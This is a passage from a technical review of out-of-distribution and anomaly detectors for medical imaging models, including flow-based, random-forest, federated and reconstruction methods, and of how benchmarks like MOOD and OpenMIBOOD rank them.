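Performance on simulated faults varied widely, with an AUROC of 1.000 for motion and noise but 0.616 for low resolution. Stroke was the hardest diagnosis to detect, with an AUROC of 0.590. The overall AUROC was 0.846. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the OOD scans, the detector also flagged 105 of the 155 familiar scans (67.7%), a false-alarm rate few clinics could accept.

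The researchers trained the flow only on familiar images but used OOD images to choose the best version. For the brain model, these were T2-weighted scans. The method therefore needs a small set of OOD images during development, and a different set might have led the researchers to choose a different version.

In a hospital, the flow needs access to the classifier's inner layers, but not to the training images or their stored features. The developer has to train the flow once, and Lotfi and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics card. Training on half the data lowered the brain-scan AUROC only from 0.846 to 0.829. Since the classifier doesn't change, a hospital could add the flow to a regulator-approved model without altering the model's answers.

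### RF-Deep and a few foreign scans

RF-Deep, the detector from the lung-tumour study, gives up the idea of learning only from familiar images. It works as follows:

1. The segmentation model outlines what it takes to be a tumour.
2. The software cuts out four overlapping blocks around the outline and computes 1,488 features for each.
3. A random forest, a set of 1,000 decision trees, estimates from each block's features whether the scan is foreign. It has learned this from labelled examples of familiar and foreign scans.
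4. The software averages the four estimates.

The forest uses only the area around the supposed tumour, so it compares that area with real tumours instead of comparing whole scans. Training it on just 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar scans gave average AUROCs above 0.90.

The study compared RF-Deep with the Mahalanobis distance on the same features. The table gives the FPR@95, which here is the share of foreign scans that each detector accepted. "Type left out" means the forest was trained on the other three foreign collections but not the one in that row.

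| Foreign scans | Mahalanobis | RF-Deep, type known | RF-Deep, type left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, blood clot in the lung | 45.1% | 15.2% | 25.7% |
| Chest, negative for COVID-19 | 58.5% | 25.5% | 43.2% |
| Abdomen, kidney cancer | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Abdomen, healthy pancreas | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The last column is the better guide for a disease that nobody anticipated. Its figures may still be too favourable, because when one chest collection was left out, another remained in the training data. The detector may also have learned to tell the collections apart, as in Wollek and colleagues' tests. Adding blocks from elsewhere in the scan during training lowered the 43.2% figure to 34.2%.

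RF-Deep cannot check a scan if the model outlines no tumour, which happened on about one in ten foreign scans. The researchers suggest treating a missing outline as a warning. That works for patients with a confirmed tumour, but in screening it would flag most healthy people.

A hospital would need access to the segmentation model's encoder and a few dozen labelled scans, including examples of the kinds of unfamiliar scan it expects. Scans showing rare chest diseases are hard to collect, while misrouted abdominal scans are easy to find. The forest adds little computation, and most of the extra computation comes from running the encoder on the four blocks.

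### DIsoN and one training run per image

Comparing a new image with the training images themselves should reveal more than comparing it with a summary of them, but developers often can't send those images to hospitals. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison without moving images from either the developer or the hospital. For each new image, it trains a network to tell that image apart from the training set and measures how long this takes. An image with a foreign object or stain should take less time to separate than an ordinary one.

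The network starts with the feature layers of the diagnostic model and a new yes/no output. In each round, the hospital trains a copy on the new image, with "yes" as the correct answer, while the developer trains another copy on the training images, with "no" as the correct answer. The software then averages the two sets of weights:

$$\theta_{\text{next}} = 0.8\,\theta_{\text{developer}} + 0.2\,\theta_{\text{hospital}}$$

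Training stops when the combined network reliably recognises the new image and correctly rejects at least 85% of the training images. The fewer rounds this takes, the more unfamiliar the image is. Random rotations, crops or contrast changes make it harder for the network to memorise the new image. The better version of DIsoN compares the image only with training images of the class that the diagnostic model predicted.

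On pathology patches from Gutbrod and colleagues' benchmark, this version had an average AUROC of 69.0% for near-OOD images (other tumour types) and 98.3% for far-OOD images (different stains). A threshold that caught 95% of the near-OOD patches also rejected about 81% of the familiar ones, while a threshold that caught 95% of the far-OOD patches rejected 5%. For detecting pacemakers as the unfamiliar feature on chest X-rays, the AUROC was 83.9%. Direct access to the training images evidently doesn't make closely related tissue easy to detect as unfamiliar.

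DIsoN also needs far more computation to check an image than the other detectors. Wagner and colleagues report about 40 seconds to 4 minutes per image on a workstation graphics card, so at the slowest speed one card could check 15 images an hour. The hospital needs a working connection to the developer and hardware that can train a network. The developer has to keep the training images and a server available for as long as the model is in use. The hospital sends out only weights, but weights trained on a single patient's image may still reveal something about it, so a privacy review would have to cover the exchange.

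## Finding abnormalities by reconstruction in brain MRI

Another way to check a scan needs no diagnostic model. Developers train a generative model, a network that produces images, on scans of healthy brains only. The model then redraws each new scan, and software compares the result with the original. If the model can draw only healthy tissue, a tumour will be missing from the redrawn scan and will stand out in the difference. The diffusion detectors for pathology slides work on the same principle, with clean tissue in place of healthy brains. Unlike a likelihood score for the whole image, the difference also shows where the abnormality is. Nobody has to outline lesions for training, so in principle the method can find diseases too rare for anyone to have collected examples.

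### Four ways to redraw a brain

In an autoencoder, an encoder network compresses a slice $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, and a decoder network redraws the slice from that list as $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both networks to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible on healthy slices. The main version tested in *Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images* (Baur, Denner and colleagues, 2020) compressed each slice from 16,384 pixels to 128 numbers. These can describe the overall shape of a brain but not every detail, and the model was not trained to encode tumours because no training slice contained one.

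A variational autoencoder (VAE) also controls where the lists of numbers lie. For each number, the encoder gives a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$, and the decoder works from a random draw. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_1 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. That term is zero when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1, so it packs the lists for healthy brains into one region. The decoder then gets practice at drawing a healthy brain from almost any point in it. In a slower variant called restoration, the software starts with the patient's scan and alters it in 500 small steps, until it still resembles the original but its list of numbers is typical of a healthy brain.

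In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network learns to generate healthy slices from random numbers, while a second learns to distinguish them from real slices. The first is trained to produce slices that the second classifies as real. To reconstruct a patient's scan, the software must find the random numbers that give the closest match. Early versions searched for them step by step, but a later one, f-AnoGAN, uses an encoder to find them in a single pass.

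A diffusion model doesn't need a short list. As in the pathology detectors, the software adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the scan,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

and the model removes it gradually. The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ runs from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise).

### From an error map to a mask or a score

With any of these models, the error map is $r = |x - \hat{x}|$, computed at every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. Baur and colleagues turned it into a lesion mask as follows:

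1. They removed errors at the edge of the brain, where the folds differ so much between people that the models redraw them badly.
2. For multiple sclerosis (MS), which leaves many small lesions in the brain, they kept only voxels that were brighter in the scan than in the redrawn version.
3. They smoothed the map to remove isolated errors.
4. They applied a threshold and discarded any group of fewer than eight voxels.

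The second step relies on knowing that MS lesions are bright on the type of scan used. A detector for unknown diseases can't use such a rule.

To get one score for the whole scan, the software can average the errors or add up the volume of the mask. *Emergency triage of brain computed tomography via anomaly detection* scores each head CT scan by how far its densities differ from those of the closest normal scan a GAN can generate, and moves high-scoring scans up the radiologists' list.

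Averaging the reconstruction error over the whole brain can hide small lesions. Suppose a brain has 1.4 million voxels, with an error of 0.05 per voxel in healthy tissue and 0.5 in lesions. A lesion of 106 voxels, the average size in one public MS collection, raises the average error by less than 0.1%. A tumour of 18,000 voxels raises it by about 12%. A new scanner that raised the error in healthy tissue from 0.05 to 0.055 would raise the average by 10%, almost as much as the tumour.

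A method can also score well on slices when its error map is wrong. In *MIRTO*, a protocol for testing these methods, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026) found that one diffusion model's maps had their axes in the wrong order. This lowered the AUROC for individual voxels from 0.873 to 0.583 but hardly changed the AUROC for slices. They warn that any map that tracks how much brain a slice contains can score well on slices.

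### Blurred brains and copied lesions

Reconstruction finds abnormalities only if the model redraws healthy tissue accurately and cannot redraw disease. Both assumptions are doubtful, and changing the model to better satisfy one tends to make it satisfy the other less well.

None of the models that Baur and colleagues tested left healthy regions intact while replacing lesions with plausible healthy tissue. Autoencoders that compressed each image to 128 numbers blurred the whole brain, which produced reconstruction errors along normal folds and borders. One GAN-based model produced the sharpest images, but the anatomy often differed from the patient's, so its reconstruction errors included ordinary differences between healthy people.

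In the same study, a second autoencoder had room for more detail because it kept an 8 × 8 grid with 128 numbers at each position, or 8,192 in total, which is half the number of pixels. It redrew healthy tissue better, but it redrew lesions too. Its best Dice score on MS scans was 0.231, compared with 0.389 for the autoencoder with 128 numbers. Larger networks also redrew large tumours better.

Reconstruction accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model detects lesions. On the MS scans, the VAE's error was 56% higher than the plain autoencoder's on healthy tissue, but 79% higher on lesions. This wider gap helped raise the best Dice score to 0.469. Baur and colleagues concluded that a clear separation between errors on healthy tissue and errors on lesions matters more than accurate reconstruction.

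### The noise level in a diffusion model

In a diffusion model, which of the two faults is worse depends on the amount of noise added. If there is too little, the tumour remains visible and the model restores it with the rest of the image. Too much noise also hides the patient's cortical folds, so the model has to generate those as well as the tissue that should replace the tumour.

A simplified calculation shows why a good compromise is hard to find. Take a patch of $n$ pixels that differs from its surroundings by $c$. After the software adds independent noise to each pixel, the patch stands out from the noise by a ratio of

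$$c\,\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\frac{\bar{\alpha}_t}{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

because averaging over $n$ pixels reduces the noise by $\sqrt{n}$. The table compares a tumour of 100 pixels with a detail of a normal fold that covers 4 pixels, both with $c = 0.5$.

| Noise setting $\bar{\alpha}_t$ | Tumour | Fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

At the middle setting, the noise hides the fold but not the tumour, so the model may copy the tumour and get the fold wrong. Noise strong enough to hide the tumour also destroys the fold. Training on healthy brains helps somewhat, because the model has never learned to generate tumours, but it can't recover the shape of this patient's folds.

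One remedy is to use coarser noise. *Denoising Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI* (2022) generated noise at low resolution and enlarged it, which can hide lesion-sized patches while leaving finer detail readable. A simple denoising network using this noise beat VAEs at finding tumours. Other researchers give the diffusion model a summary of the original scan so that it keeps the scan's contrast. Another method, AutoDDPM, redraws only the regions that seem abnormal, so it depends on the software choosing the right regions.

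### Plain brightness as a rival

Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert (2021), in *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI*, asked whether the models of the time were better than simply looking for bright spots. They used FLAIR, an MRI sequence on which MS lesions and most tumours look bright. Their method needs no training. It adjusts each scan's contrast, marks every voxel above a brightness threshold and discards groups of fewer than 20 voxels.

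They compared it with Baur and colleagues' published results for two public MS collections. The table gives the best Dice score each method could reach with a threshold chosen on the test scans.

| Method | MSLUB | MSSEG2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 128 numbers | 0.271 | 0.185 |
| Autoencoder, 8 × 8 grid | 0.154 | 0.106 |
| VAE | 0.323 | 0.257 |
| VAE with restoration | 0.333 | 0.272 |
| f-AnoGAN | 0.283 | 0.342 |
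| Brightness threshold | 0.374 | 0.431 |

The lead was smaller in area under the precision-recall curve, and VAE restoration was slightly ahead on MSLUB. In a separate comparison on four slices per scan, the threshold scored 0.738 for tumours and a much more complex Transformer model scored 0.759, but the threshold was well ahead on two collections of small lesions.

The blur explains much of this. If a model redrew every brain as a uniform grey $m$, the error at a voxel of brightness $x$ would be $x - m$, so ranking voxels by error would be the same as ranking them by brightness. Meissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier models did something close to this, and that subtracting the redrawn brain made the error map worse than the original scan for finding abnormalities.

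A brightness threshold can't find a dark lesion or a shrunken region, so it can't replace a detector of unknown diseases. But it does show that a good score on bright lesions is weak evidence that a model has learned normal anatomy. Three years later, in *MedIAnomaly* (2024), this baseline still came second for outlining tumours on FLAIR, ahead of methods based on diffusion models.

Researchers still use brightness as a baseline. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee tested four methods on scans from 312 people with brain tumours, and included brightness baselines on both T2-weighted and FLAIR scans. They don't consider the FLAIR baseline a fair competitor, because the four methods received only T2-weighted scans. Comparisons between methods depended on the choice of threshold, and one significant lead in Dice disappeared when the researchers compared the methods at the same volume of false alarms.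 They developed their protocol on the same 312 people, and they call all their tests exploratory.

### How well the models learn normal anatomy

If bright lesions are too easy a test, researchers can examine the redrawn brains instead. *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection* (Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues, 2025) proposes three measures. The first compares each redrawn scan with the original, the second compares the redrawn scans as a group with scans of healthy people, and the third checks whether the model preserved healthy regions and corrected abnormal ones. A model that only copies its input does well on the first measure and badly on the other two.

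The models were trained on healthy T1-weighted scans and tested on 171 abnormalities of many kinds, including swelling, masses and enlarged ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled spaces). The F1 score combines the share of abnormalities found with the share of detections that were correct.

| Model | Abnormalities found | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 90 | 11.6% |
| f-AnoGAN | 99 | 11.7% |
| Diffusion, Gaussian noise | 114 | 14.6% |
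| Diffusion, simplex noise (coarser) | 133 | 23.1% |
| AutoDDPM | 159 | 41.5% |

A plain autoencoder found none of the 26 masses, as expected of a model that copies its input. AutoDDPM found all 26, but its F1 score was much less impressive. If that score came from pooled counts, about three-quarters of the marks would be false alarms. This is only a rough guide, because the published score is an average over kinds of abnormality. AutoDDPM also outlined small strokes poorly, with a best Dice score of 0.086, compared with 0.378 for large ones.

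Bercea and colleagues found that models with high scores on all three measures tended to detect more kinds of abnormality. This is partly expected, because a model scores well on the third measure by changing abnormal regions and leaving healthy ones alone, which almost by definition produces a good error map. Their more useful finding is that Dice can give a better redrawing a lower score. People who outline strokes often include healthy tissue inside the affected area, so if a model correctly leaves that tissue unchanged, its error map overlaps less with the outline.

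They also asked 16 radiologists to rate original and redrawn scans without telling them which were which. The radiologists often took AutoDDPM's images for real. But a realistic image may still show the wrong anatomy for that patient, and the radiologists couldn't check this because they didn't see each redrawn scan next to its original.

### Larger tests and rarer diseases

Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, ran a test closer to clinical conditions. They trained on healthy scans from people aged 6 to 89, with almost 3,000 scans for each of two MRI sequences. For each method, they fixed one threshold using separate scans that contained strokes, tumours, MS lesions and other white-matter damage. Many earlier studies had chosen the best threshold on the test set. A clinic could do this only if it already knew the disease.

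Dice scores ranged from about 0.03 to 0.65, and methods related to diffusion models did best overall. All methods did worse on smaller lesions. On healthy brains, every method raised more false alarms in older people than in younger ones and more in men than in women. Scans from older, weaker magnets led to the most false alarms. Frotscher and colleagues judge none of the methods ready for clinical use.

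More healthy scans probably won't solve this, since most of the methods did about as well with 92 training scans as with the full set. A model can learn from healthy people how much brains vary, but not which variations are harmful. A wide ventricle produces the same size of error whether it comes from ordinary ageing or disease. For this reason, some researchers are moving away from comparing voxels. *BrainNorm* (2026) argues that voxel errors mix real shrinkage with imaging noise, and compares learned descriptions of the anatomy instead.

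Even that benchmark covers only a few common diseases, and other benchmarks, such as the MOOD challenge, have used artificial abnormalities. *NOVA* (Bercea, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on 281 rare conditions, using 906 scans from a teaching archive. Pairs of readers marked the abnormal areas, and a senior neuroradiologist settled 247 cases on which they disagreed. The scans vary in sequence and viewing direction, and the researchers left them as they were.

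NOVA's published baselines come from general vision-language models, which take images and text, rather than from models trained on healthy brains. The best of the three tested for location found 406 of 1,068 abnormalities and drew 672 false boxes, though these figures are out of date because the models are from early 2025. The main promised advantage of reconstruction, finding diseases that no model was trained to find, has not yet been tested on NOVA. A reconstruction model trained on one MRI sequence would probably do badly at first, because it would redraw unfamiliar sequences wrongly all over the brain.

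### Lesion finder or gate

A gate should check whether a scan suits the model behind it, but a generative model trained on healthy brains checks whether a brain looks healthy. For a program that outlines tumours, these criteria are nearly opposite, so a better detector would reject more of the scans the program is meant for. Developers could instead train the generative model on the program's own training scans, which include tumours, but it would then learn to reconstruct tumours and might reconstruct an unfamiliar disease too.

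The mismatch disappears if the next program is designed for normal anatomy. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* (2026) tested a gate of this kind for radiotherapy planning. The gate was trained on normal pelvic scans and flagged images whose compressed representation and reconstruction were both unusual. On clinical cases, which included hip implants and radiation applicators, it had an AUROC of 0.95 and caught 90.9% of abnormal scans, with false alarms on 5% of normal ones. A separate model for brain scans had an AUROC of only 0.81. Large metal objects are evidently easier to detect than the varied abnormalities in the brain collection.

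Sensitivity to the scanner is unwanted in a lesion detector but partly useful in a gate that screens scans for another program, because an unfamiliar scanner may cause errors in that program too. But users can't tell from the score whether the scanner, the patient's age or a tumour raised it, so a gate could reject older patients' scans more often for no good reason.

On present evidence, reconstruction is better suited to pointing a radiologist to a suspicious area than to screening another model's inputs. *StRegA* (2022), a VAE-based method, often marked too little of a tumour, but it sensibly argues that a rough location may be enough to help a radiologist sort scans. For diseases with plenty of labelled examples, a model trained on those labels outlines lesions more accurately. *Combining Reconstruction-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Supervised Segmentation for Brain MRIs*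 acknowledges this and proposes using both. Reconstruction would then have to prove useful for the remaining diseases, and a hospital would first need to measure its false alarms on healthy people of different ages, on each of its own scanners.

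## How the detectors compare on medical benchmarks

Researchers often test their own detectors on images they chose. A benchmark runs many detectors on the same images so that readers can compare the scores, but which detector scores highest can still depend on the images the benchmark's creators chose.

### Choosing the images

A benchmark's builders use one part of the familiar data to train the diagnostic model, another to tune the detectors and a third to test them. They then choose OOD sets to represent what could go wrong in a clinic, and decide whether the detectors may use any OOD images before the test. This matters because many detectors have settings to tune, such as the size of ODIN's change to the pixels, and some must learn from labelled OOD examples before they can work.

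Cao and colleagues discuss three ways to tune and test detectors in a benchmark. The first uses different images from the same OOD set for tuning and testing, which they call overly optimistic. The second withholds all OOD images until the test. They chose the third, which tunes on some OOD sets and tests on others, because a developer can collect some kinds of unfit image but can't anticipate them all. They had 14 sets of images unrelated to a chest model's task, so they picked three at random for tuning and tested on the other 11.

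Tuning and testing a detector on the same OOD set can greatly overstate its performance. Suppose a detector for tissue slides combines a measure of colour with a measure of cell shape, and is tuned on OOD slides that all have a bluer stain. Colour alone separates these from the familiar slides, so the detector learns to ignore shape. Its AUROC would be 1 on more slides from the bluer set, but 0.5 on slides of an unknown tumour with the usual stain and oddly shaped cells.

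The results depend just as much on the OOD sets. Abdi and colleagues use "near-OOD" for classes held out of the in-distribution dataset, which removes many of the clues that a different source would add. In the benchmarks of Gutbrod and colleagues, most near-OOD images also come from other equipment or hospitals. A detector can therefore have a high near-OOD score on one benchmark and a low one on the other without the results contradicting each other.

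### Chest films, retinas and lymph nodes

Cao and colleagues tested detectors on four models, one each for frontal chest X-rays, side-view chest X-rays, retinal photographs and lymph-node tissue. They used their three categories of unfit image (unrelated, incorrectly prepared and unseen disease) for every model except the lymph-node one, which had no unseen-disease category, for a total of eleven tests.

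A binary classifier had the best average accuracy and was the simplest of the leading methods. It learns from the tuning images to label the diagnostic model's features as familiar or OOD. The Mahalanobis distance also did better on average than the autoencoders, which need a second network.

For the first three models, many detectors could detect unrelated and incorrectly prepared images. But for unseen diseases, no method was significantly more accurate than chance at detecting chest films that showed one of the four findings left out of training. Only three of the eleven tests involve unseen images, so a detector can have a good average and still be useless for detecting them.

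The binary classifier's win also depended on the benchmark providing OOD examples, because the classifier can't be trained without them. Cao and colleagues suspect that it did well because it could learn from several OOD sets at once. In a further experiment, the gap between the top four methods narrowed as the researchers added more sets. For retinal photographs, there was only one OOD set of incorrectly prepared images and one of unseen images. The tuning and test images in those tests therefore apparently came from the same set, which Cao and colleagues call too optimistic.

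### A challenge with a secret test set

The organisers of the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge tried to prevent teams from tuning their programs to the test. *MOOD 2020* (Zimmerer, Full and colleagues, 2022) reports that teams received 800 brain MRI scans and 550 abdominal CT scans without apparent anomalies, then submitted programs that the organisers ran on hidden scans. The organisers also kept the kinds of anomaly secret. Some anomalies were real medical conditions, but the organisers made most of them by altering normal scans, for example by adding a tumour, removing slices, blurring the whole scan or inserting a picture of a gorilla.

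Eight teams submitted valid methods for scoring whole scans. The winning team blended a patch from one normal scan into another and trained a network to find the patch. Its method had an average precision of 0.962 for brains and 0.874 for abdomens. Average precision is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds, and random guessing scores roughly the share of abnormal scans in the test. The organisers kept that share secret, so outsiders can't tell how far above guessing 0.874 is. On abdomens, the top four teams were within 0.005 of each other, so the ranking there means little.

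Changes to a whole scan were easier to detect than local ones. For most kinds of anomaly, a threshold that caught 95% of them would have reduced the number of scans a physician had to inspect by less than half. Zimmerer and colleagues conclude that the methods' performance varied too much between anomalies to recommend any of them for clinical use.

The winner also came first on a much simpler test, in which the organisers placed spheres and cubes of random brightness in the scans. Zimmerer and colleagues suggest that developers could therefore use simple objects to test new methods. The result could also mean that the challenge mostly rewards finding pasted-in objects, which the winning network was trained to do.

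### Counting grey levels

MOOD doesn't include a diagnostic model, so it can't test detectors that need a model's features or outputs. *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark built around two models. One outlines nodules in chest CT scans, and the other outlines vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour, in brain MRI scans. The benchmark's 13 tests include images from other scanners, patient groups and parts of the body, as well as images with simulated faults.

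They also entered their own method, which uses no neural network. It rescales each scan's brightness, measures the share of voxels in each brightness band, and uses PCA to reduce these shares to fewer dimensions. The score is the distance to the closest training scan. It does not depend on where voxels are in the scan, so shuffling them would leave it unchanged.

The table gives each detector's FPR@95, which here is the share of OOD scans that it accepted. "Compressed features" is an earlier method that measures distances between summaries of the segmentation network's features. "Pasted anomalies" is a reimplementation of the approach that won MOOD.

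| OOD scans | Grey-level counts | Compressed features | Pasted anomalies | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, head | 0% | 0% | 12% | 51% |
| CT, abdomen | 51% | 13% | 56% | 93% |
| CT, COVID-19 | 54% | 75% | 51% | 58% |
| CT, other scanners | 88% | 89% | 73% | 90% |
| MRI, different tumour | 0% | 0% | 10% | 81% |
| MRI, other scanners | 0% | 0% | 15% | 66% |
| MRI, simulated motion | 0% | 58% | 73% | 88% |
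| Average over all 13 tests | 25% | 31% | 38% | 75% |

The ensemble was not much use, since guessing would give 95%. Counting grey levels had the best average but did badly on most of the CT tests. A change of scanner was obvious in MRI and nearly invisible in CT, probably because CT brightness has a fixed physical scale and MRI brightness doesn't.

The winning method has some support beyond its designers' own evaluation. *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection* came from a group that had already entered an early version of the method in MOOD 2022, and *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022) reports that that version placed second for whole scans. *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge* (2023) confirms that the test set was still confidential that year.

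Vasiliuk and colleagues use simple methods, such as comparing grey levels, to find out what a test measures. They don't claim that grey levels alone are enough for a hospital. Even a detector that scored scans by the total volume of the outlined tumour let through only 1% of the scans with a different brain tumour and none of the scans of healthy brains. The healthy scans also lacked the contrast agent present in the training scans and came from other manufacturers' machines, so a detector could pass that test without recognising that the tumour was missing. And if the model correctly outlines nothing in a healthy brain, the detector scores better on the benchmark for rejecting that correct answer.

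Another test blurs, adds noise to or changes the contrast of a random block of the scan, damage that no scanner produces. The pasted-anomaly method did best on the CT version, accepting 11% of the damaged scans, because its training uses very similar damage. But it accepted 88% of MRI scans with simulated spikes in k-space, a fault that real scanners produce.

### OpenMIBOOD

Gutbrod and colleagues' OpenMIBOOD covers 14 datasets and 24 post-hoc methods. It has three separate benchmarks, each with its own classifier:

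- The tumour-slide model sorts small crops into dividing cells, cells that only look as if they are dividing, and other tissue. Its near-OOD crops come from other tumour types.
- The surgery model names one of six instruments in a video frame, or reports that there is none. Its near-OOD frames show other instruments, including robotic ones used on pigs' kidneys. Its far-OOD frames show bowel polyps and cataract operations.
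- The brain model distinguishes Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition on T1-weighted MRI. Its near-OOD scans show strokes or large tumours, or are CT scans. Its far-OOD scans show the heart or the abdomen.

The table gives AUROCs in percent for near-OOD images, with the average FPR@95 in the last column.

| Detector | Tumour slides | Surgery | Brain | Average AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
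| MDSEns | 91.84 | 97.11 | 99.46 | 96.14 | 11.97% |
| ViM | 62.67 | 81.14 | 98.40 | 80.74 | 48.79% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 63.21 | 76.48 | 96.15 | 78.61 | 51.29% |
| Top probability (maximum softmax) | 55.90 | 50.16 | 53.50 | 53.19 | 91.71% |
| Energy | 56.85 | 40.18 | 49.39 | 48.81 | 92.33% |

ViM averaged 80.74 across the three domains, but its performance varied widely between them. It was nearly perfect on brain images and not far above chance on tumour slides, where the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better. Far-OOD images were sometimes harder to detect than near-OOD ones. On surgical frames, ViM's AUROC fell from 81.14 for near-OOD to 55.34 for far-OOD.

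The familiar test sets are small. According to the supplement by Gutbrod and colleagues, they contain 251 crops from five tumour slides, 427 surgical frames and 181 brain scans. All 427 surgical frames come from a video of one operation. If that operation had unusual lighting, it would affect every detector's score, so a lead of two or three points on the surgery benchmark is weak evidence that one detector is better.

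### Why the winner comes with a warning

MDSEns computes the Mahalanobis distance at several layers of the network and weights each layer. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its results may be misleading. Unlike the other methods, MDSEns uses early layers, which respond to colours and edges and therefore to the scanner and stain. It did much worse on a tumour type whose slides came from the same scanner and laboratory as the familiar ones. Most of the near-OOD sets differ from the familiar data in equipment as well as content, so MDSEns could score well on them without detecting anything about the disease.

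The tuning probably helped too. MDSEns learns its weights from familiar and OOD images, and these OOD images came from the same near-OOD sets as the test images. To test how much the weights depend on this choice, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) learned them from one OOD set at a time in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*. Early layers got the most weight for some tumour slides, middle layers for some surgical frames and late layers for everyday photographs. Even two near-OOD sets of photographs led to different weights. A hospital that tuned MDSEns on slides from a new scanner could therefore get weights that are unsuitable for detecting a new disease.

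### More confident about the wrong instruments

The top probability and the energy score did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. One instrument in the surgery benchmark shows why. The model's average confidence was 79.07% when it labelled familiar frames "grasper", but 94.04% when it gave that label to frames of robotic instruments from the pig operations. Any confidence threshold that rejected most of the robotic frames would also have rejected most of the real graspers.

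Gutbrod and colleagues found that the features of the robotic frames lay mostly near those of the grasper. They suggest that the model had learned to use the grasper label for instruments that didn't clearly belong to another class. Detectors that rely on the model's outputs had an average AUROC of only 33.71 on these frames.

The bowel-polyp frames are weaker evidence against the confidence-based detectors. The model gave "no instrument" higher scores on these frames than on familiar ones, which the benchmark counts as a failure of those detectors. But only ten of the 1,000 polyp images contain an instrument, so the model was nearly always right to be confident. A clinic would still want a detector to reject these frames, because they weren't meant for this model.

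### Rankings from everyday photographs

On everyday photographs, the order is often reversed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) lists near-OOD AUROCs for a model trained on small photographs of 100 kinds of object. Energy scores 80.9, the top probability 80.3 and the Mahalanobis distance 58.7. MDSEns does even worse on photographs, with an error rate (apparently FPR@95) of 91.75% on near-OOD photographs in *RankOOD* (2025), compared with 54.82% for the top probability. A developer who chose a detector from these tables would probably reject the two distance methods that did well in OpenMIBOOD.

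Cao and colleagues had seen the same thing five years earlier. The methods that did best in their study were almost the opposite of those that did best in a study of photographs, even though both studies used the same code for the methods they shared.

Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that familiar images may form tighter groups in feature space because medical images vary less than photographs and medical models tend to have few labels. An unfamiliar image would then stand out by its distance. The average standard deviation of pixel brightness was about 0.15 in the tumour and surgery data and 0.226 in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The choice of OOD sets could also help explain the result, because a different scanner or stain leaves traces in the features that may not affect the model's answer.

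ViM came closest to working in both settings, with an average AUROC of 72.08 on the ImageNet benchmark. It combines the residual with the energy score, which usually improves detection but can make it worse. On frames with moderate smoke, energy had an AUROC of 23.74, and ViM did noticeably worse than the residual alone.

### The critique from digital pathology

Oh and colleagues argued in 2024 that earlier tests of detectors on tissue slides were badly designed. In some, images counted as OOD even though the model's labels still applied to them, such as a prostate biopsy that included some bowel tissue. Others used OOD images that were too easy to detect, such as slides with different dyes, a criticism they also made of Cao and colleagues' benchmark. Some relied on private data or left out recent detectors such as ViM.

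They instead leave some classes out of training and test on those. The unseen tissue then comes from the same collection as the familiar tissue, and the model clearly has no label for it. For images with simulated faults, they test only whether the detector catches the model's errors.

Part of this criticism applies to OpenMIBOOD, which appeared a year later. The labels of its tumour-slide model still fit the near-OOD crops, because a dividing cell in another type of tumour is still a dividing cell. Some of the confidence counted as failure on these crops may have been justified.

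Oh and colleagues' results give reason not to trust any single ranking. The table shows AUROCs in percent for unseen types of bowel tissue. Both rows use the same test images and network architecture, but the pretraining differs in both method and images. The first network learned from labelled photographs, and the second learned from pathology slides without labels.

| Pretraining | Top probability | Mahalanobis | ViM | Nearest neighbours |
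|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 84.72 | 76.45 | 84.38 | 87.25 |
| Pathology slides | 81.82 | 87.79 | 91.44 | 92.08 |

The top probability outperforms the Mahalanobis distance by eight points with the first model but trails it by six with the second. A model update could therefore reverse the ranking of two detectors at a hospital, even if the patients and scanners stayed the same.

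### Which rankings hold

On medical images, detectors that use a model's features usually beat those that use only its outputs. Cao and colleagues found this on average, Gutbrod and colleagues in all three domains, and Oh and colleagues on unseen tissue. Exceptions include the first row of the last table and one of Berger and colleagues' chest X-ray tests, in which the top probability beat the Mahalanobis distance.

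ViM has the most consistent record of the individual methods. It ranks first on OpenMIBOOD when MDSEns is excluded, and Oh and colleagues judged it generally the best for unseen classes. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also found it the strongest existing method in its comparison on skin images and bowel tissue, although the bowel images come from a collection that Oh and colleagues also used. Even so, ViM's AUROC on tumour slides is only 62.67, so a method can rank well and still detect poorly.

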